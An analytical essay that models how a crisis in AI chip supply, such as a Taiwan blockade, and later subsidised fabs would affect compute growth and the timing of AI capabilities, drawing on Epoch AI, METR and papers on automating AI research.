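The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the world's output of AI chips, measured in computing power, grows at a continuous rate g without a crisis. In a crisis, output falls by a fraction d, stays flat for T years and then grows at rate h. If output just before the crisis is 1, then after t years it is e^(gt) on the no-crisis path and (1 − d) × e^(h(t − T)) on the crisis path. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the crossover date:

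t = (hT − ln(1 − d)) / (h − g)

There is no crossover unless h is greater than g.

Suppose output would have doubled every year without a crisis, so that g is ln 2, or about 0.69. A mild crisis cuts output by 10% and holds it at that level for six months. If output then grows 2.2-fold a year, it overtakes the no-crisis path 5.2 years after the crisis began. If it triples every year, it does so after 1.6 years. If a severe crisis instead cuts output by 70% and holds it there for a year, overtaking takes about 21 years with 2.2-fold growth and 5.7 years with tripling.

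AI developers use chips accumulated over several years, and the shortfall in that total keeps growing until the crossover date, when chip output catches up with what it would have been without the crisis. After the severe crisis with tripling, output catches up in 5.7 years, but by then the world has received about a third less new computing power since the crisis began than it otherwise would have. The cumulative total catches up after 6.8 years.

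(This treats old chips as still in use. Epoch AI thinks that is roughly right, because AI chips last several years and output has grown so much that retiring the old ones barely changes the total.)

### How fast is AI chip output growing?

Yearly doubling is now too low an estimate. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may just have been moving from one chip generation to the next.

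Other measures give somewhat different rates. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and the total for all the major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both figures track the stock of available chips, but the model is based on growth in new output, so 2.5 is the better number.

The table shows how long the world takes to catch up, first in yearly output and then in cumulative compute.

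| Yearly growth without a crisis | Yearly growth afterwards | Mild crisis: output / cumulative | Severe crisis: output / cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.2 / 6.5 years | 21 / 22 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 / 2.4 years | 5.7 / 6.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold | Never | Never |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.6 / 4.5 years | 12.6 / 13.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 1.1 / 1.6 years | 3.4 / 4.2 years |

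Compute that grows 2.2-fold a year would overtake compute that doubles every year, but it would never catch up with compute growing at the measured rate. Tripling every year would catch up, but it would be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, the number of chips has to grow about 56% a year for total compute to grow 2.5-fold, and 88% a year for it to triple. New fabs increase only the number of chips, not the performance of each one. In the severe case, tripling will not last long enough to catch up, because the number of chips would have to grow by 88% a year for more than eleven years, which would multiply it about 1,500 times.

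A single year of sixfold growth is easier to imagine, since 2023 had one. It could happen again after a blockade, when Taiwan's fabs restart and AI developers outbid phone makers for wafers. But most of that growth would be output recovering towards the no-crisis path, and a fast recovery doesn't imply that output would keep rising above that path.

### More capacity without faster growth

Subsidies are more likely to raise output once than to make it grow faster indefinitely. If a government pays for five extra fabs and then stops, output will be higher by some fraction but will grow at the old rate.

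A permanent gain in compute of fraction s saves ln(1 + s)/g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of compute. This is how long compute would take to grow by that fraction without the crisis. The faster compute grows, the less time the gain saves.

| Permanent gain in output | Worth, if output doubles every year | Worth, if output grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
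| 50% | 7 months | 5 months |

If growth returns to 2.5-fold a year, the same formula shows that output stays about seven months behind the no-crisis path after the mild crisis and 2.3 years behind after the severe one. Even if subsidies raised capacity by 50%, which would be an enormous achievement, the gain would not fully offset the mild crisis.

### Does a crisis interrupt growth or delay it?

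This calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the industry makes no progress while output is flat and then has to resume from where it stopped. A short blockade might only interrupt production.

Suppose that, in the blockade where Taiwan's fabs lose the equivalent of eight months' production, no AI chips come out for eight months and output then returns immediately to the level it would have reached anyway. The world loses a little less than one year's output at the pre-crisis rate. If output, measured in computing power, grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be nearly 100 times the pre-crisis rate five years after the crisis began. If new fabs then add 10% to output, they will make up for the whole loss in about five weeks.

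That is the best case for the argument, and it is surprisingly good. But if the blockade delays the industry's growth by eight months, output returns at 46% below the no-crisis path and stays that far below it. Closing the gap would take 84% more capacity.

An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Nvidia's engineers could keep designing better chips during a blockade, while TSMC stopped expanding because it was short of cash. If chips kept improving but the growth in their number paused for eight months, output would resume 26% below the no-crisis path, and new fabs would have to raise it by 35% to close the gap.

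Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of advanced wafers for 2025 at 3.2–3.5 million. AI's 12% share was therefore about 400,000. If the number of AI chips grows 56% a year and each needs as much silicon as today, AI will need almost 6 million wafers in 2031. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 4% of them.

| What the blockade holds back | Extra capacity needed to return to the no-crisis path | Fabs in 2031, very roughly | Cost at $25–35 billion each |
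|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months' chips, but no growth | None | None | None |
| Growth in the number of chips | 35% | 8 or 9 | $200–300 billion |
| All growth | 84% | 20 | $500–700 billion |

These fabs would also need matching packaging and memory. Only the first row looks easy to achieve with a second CHIPS Act the size of the first, which had $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. A real blockade would probably fall between the first two rows. ASML could keep building machines and South Korea could keep making memory, but some of TSMC's process research and much of its construction would stop.

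The wafer estimate also gives the argument some support. At 56% growth, AI chips alone would need as many leading-edge wafers by about 2030 as the world made for every purpose in 2025. Fabs were not the main bottleneck in 2025, but they could become one around the time fabs begun during a crisis would open.

On the other hand, a shortage of money or electricity might limit growth before chip supply does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. If developers can't get that much money or electricity, extra fabs won't help them, and compute would reach the same limit with or without a crisis.

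### From compute to capability

More compute matters to AI mainly because it makes AI systems more capable. Three frontier companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a short crisis they could rent or buy chips from other users, which would soften the early loss for the most advanced AI. Much of any later gain in compute would likewise go to other users.

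*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to link compute to capability. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time.

In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve as developers run experiments, which also take compute, and improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. When compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows steadily too, at a rate proportional to that compute's growth rate.

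So compute affects the time horizon both directly, through training, and indirectly, through better algorithms. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates. Putting this into the model, they derive that time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that each 1% of growth in experimental compute eventually produces. They put γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute would allow tasks nearly three times as long with the same algorithms. For λ/β, they cite an estimate of 0.95 at OpenAI.

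The derivation requires γ to stay constant as compute increases. To test this, Whitfill and his co-authors compared AI models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms but used very different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic axes, one common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for models that had used their training compute inefficiently.

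The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it is limited evidence. The paper estimates most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line would predict. The paper doesn't treat the test as decisive.

In the model, if growth in compute resumes a year late, capabilities eventually run a year late too. With a permanent 10% gain in compute, chip output reaches any given level five weeks sooner, and each AI milestone also arrives five weeks sooner. Research lost during a crisis does little lasting harm in the model, because algorithms catch up with the available compute within months. That assumption favors the argument that a crisis could speed up AI, since a real research team might break up or lose its funding.

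Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If compute kept growing at its old rate, AI systems would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. On OpenAI's forecasts, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the slight flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and even for one-week tasks the delay grows from two years to seven.

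These delays come from years of slower growth, so they are a better guide to a war that holds back chipmaking for a decade than to a six-month blockade.

The dates already look too late. In the paper's trend, time horizons double every seven months, but METR (2026) finds that since 2023 they have doubled every 131 days on its newer set of tasks, or every 165 days on the older set. At the 131-day rate, they grow almost sevenfold a year.

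Growth in the world's chip output fell after 2023, but time horizons kept growing fast, which is also some evidence against the model. Individual developers may have increased their compute faster than the world total, which would fit the model. They may instead have found better training methods or started using AI to speed up their own research, and neither of these would fit it.

### What if AI speeds up its own research?

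Whitfill and his co-authors assume that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows, so in their model an extra million automated researchers would not make algorithms improve faster.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the opposite possibility seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Developers can use better AI systems for AI research almost immediately, while factories for better hardware take years to build. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Several of the paper's co-authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which are trying to build such systems.

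Progress would then speed up if this workforce grew faster than new ideas got harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three areas of AI research, all of which suggest that it would. If nothing else got in the way, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they describe the evidence on compute as mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause such a speedup.

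Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%, which is below the threshold, but the effect has been getting stronger.

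If AI research crosses that threshold before any new fabs open, early compute is worth much more than late compute. A crisis that delays the threshold by six months delays everything that follows by six months, and the new fabs can't make up that time. A 10% gain in compute is worth about five weeks of progress today, but at ten times the present pace, the same progress would take only a few days.

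Later gains in compute are more likely to outweigh the early loss if experiments remain the bottleneck in AI research. AI systems doing research would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, so the same amount of compute might produce more research in 2032 than in 2027. Extra fabs would then open just as compute became more useful. Cunningham and colleagues give this some support by noting that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

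### Would scarcity make AI more efficient?

A defender of the argument might reply that AI developers would learn to do more with less, so the early loss would be smaller than one would expect from the chip shortage. When supply returned, they would have both better methods and chips from the new fabs.

China offers some support for this, since its best models trail the American ones by only about six months despite far less compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar gap in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. (GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it.)

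But catching up is easier than leading. Chinese developers can read American research and study American models, which may explain some of their efficiency. A cutoff of Taiwan's chips would also hit the leading developers, who would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

Efficiency has also improved rapidly without scarcity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, during the biggest expansion of compute in history. Whitfill and colleagues use their own model to estimate an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. To make up for a lost year of compute growth, developers would have to find a 2.5-fold improvement beyond what they would have found anyway, with fewer chips for experiments.

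In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments take the rest. On that split, a developer short of chips could cancel its less promising experiments and still train a large model. It could also test more ideas at small scale. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. With these measures, progress could continue without visibly slowing for a year or so. After that, the loss of the cancelled experiments would begin to slow it, unless most of them had been wasteful.

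Scarcity would probably spur some extra efficiency, but there is no good evidence that this would offset the lost compute.

### Would the new fabs open in time?

If a crisis came in 2027 and the United States paid for new fabs straight away, they would open in 2031 or 2032. How much they could help depends on what AI can already do by then, and forecasts of that differ widely.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Both men's companies benefit from such expectations. The 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is far more skeptical.

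| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Before fabs from a 2027 crisis open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | Automated AI researcher | By 2028 | Yes |
| Tentative extrapolations in Chan and colleagues | AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Yes |
| Whitfill and colleagues, if compute growth continues | One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | Yes |
| Whitfill and colleagues, if compute growth slows | One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 | No |
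| *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* | Transformative general AI | Almost certainly after 2043 | No |

The milestones are different, so the dates are not directly comparable. An AI system could finish month-long software tasks years before it transformed the economy.

On the short forecasts, a crisis in 2027 would take chips away in the years when they mattered most, and the new fabs would open too late to bring the milestone forward. Their chips would still let companies run more automated researchers and other AI workers in 2032. But by then the most important research would already have been done with the chips that were left, or delayed by the shortage.

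If the milestone comes in the mid-2030s, new fabs have a better chance of helping. They would have been open for a few years, and the number of chips lost in 2027 would be tiny compared with the number made since. A mild crisis followed by generous subsidies could then bring the milestone forward by weeks or perhaps months, provided the crisis hadn't delayed the industry's growth.

Long forecasts favour the argument more than they first appear to, because compute can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for decades and a permanent gain puts output further ahead in time when growth is slow. A 10% gain is equal to about five weeks of growth at the 2.5-fold rate, but six months if output is growing by 20% a year. At that slower rate, a 50% gain is equal to more than two years of growth. But the gain would have to last, and companies planning new fabs in the 2030s might build fewer because of the subsidised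 ones.
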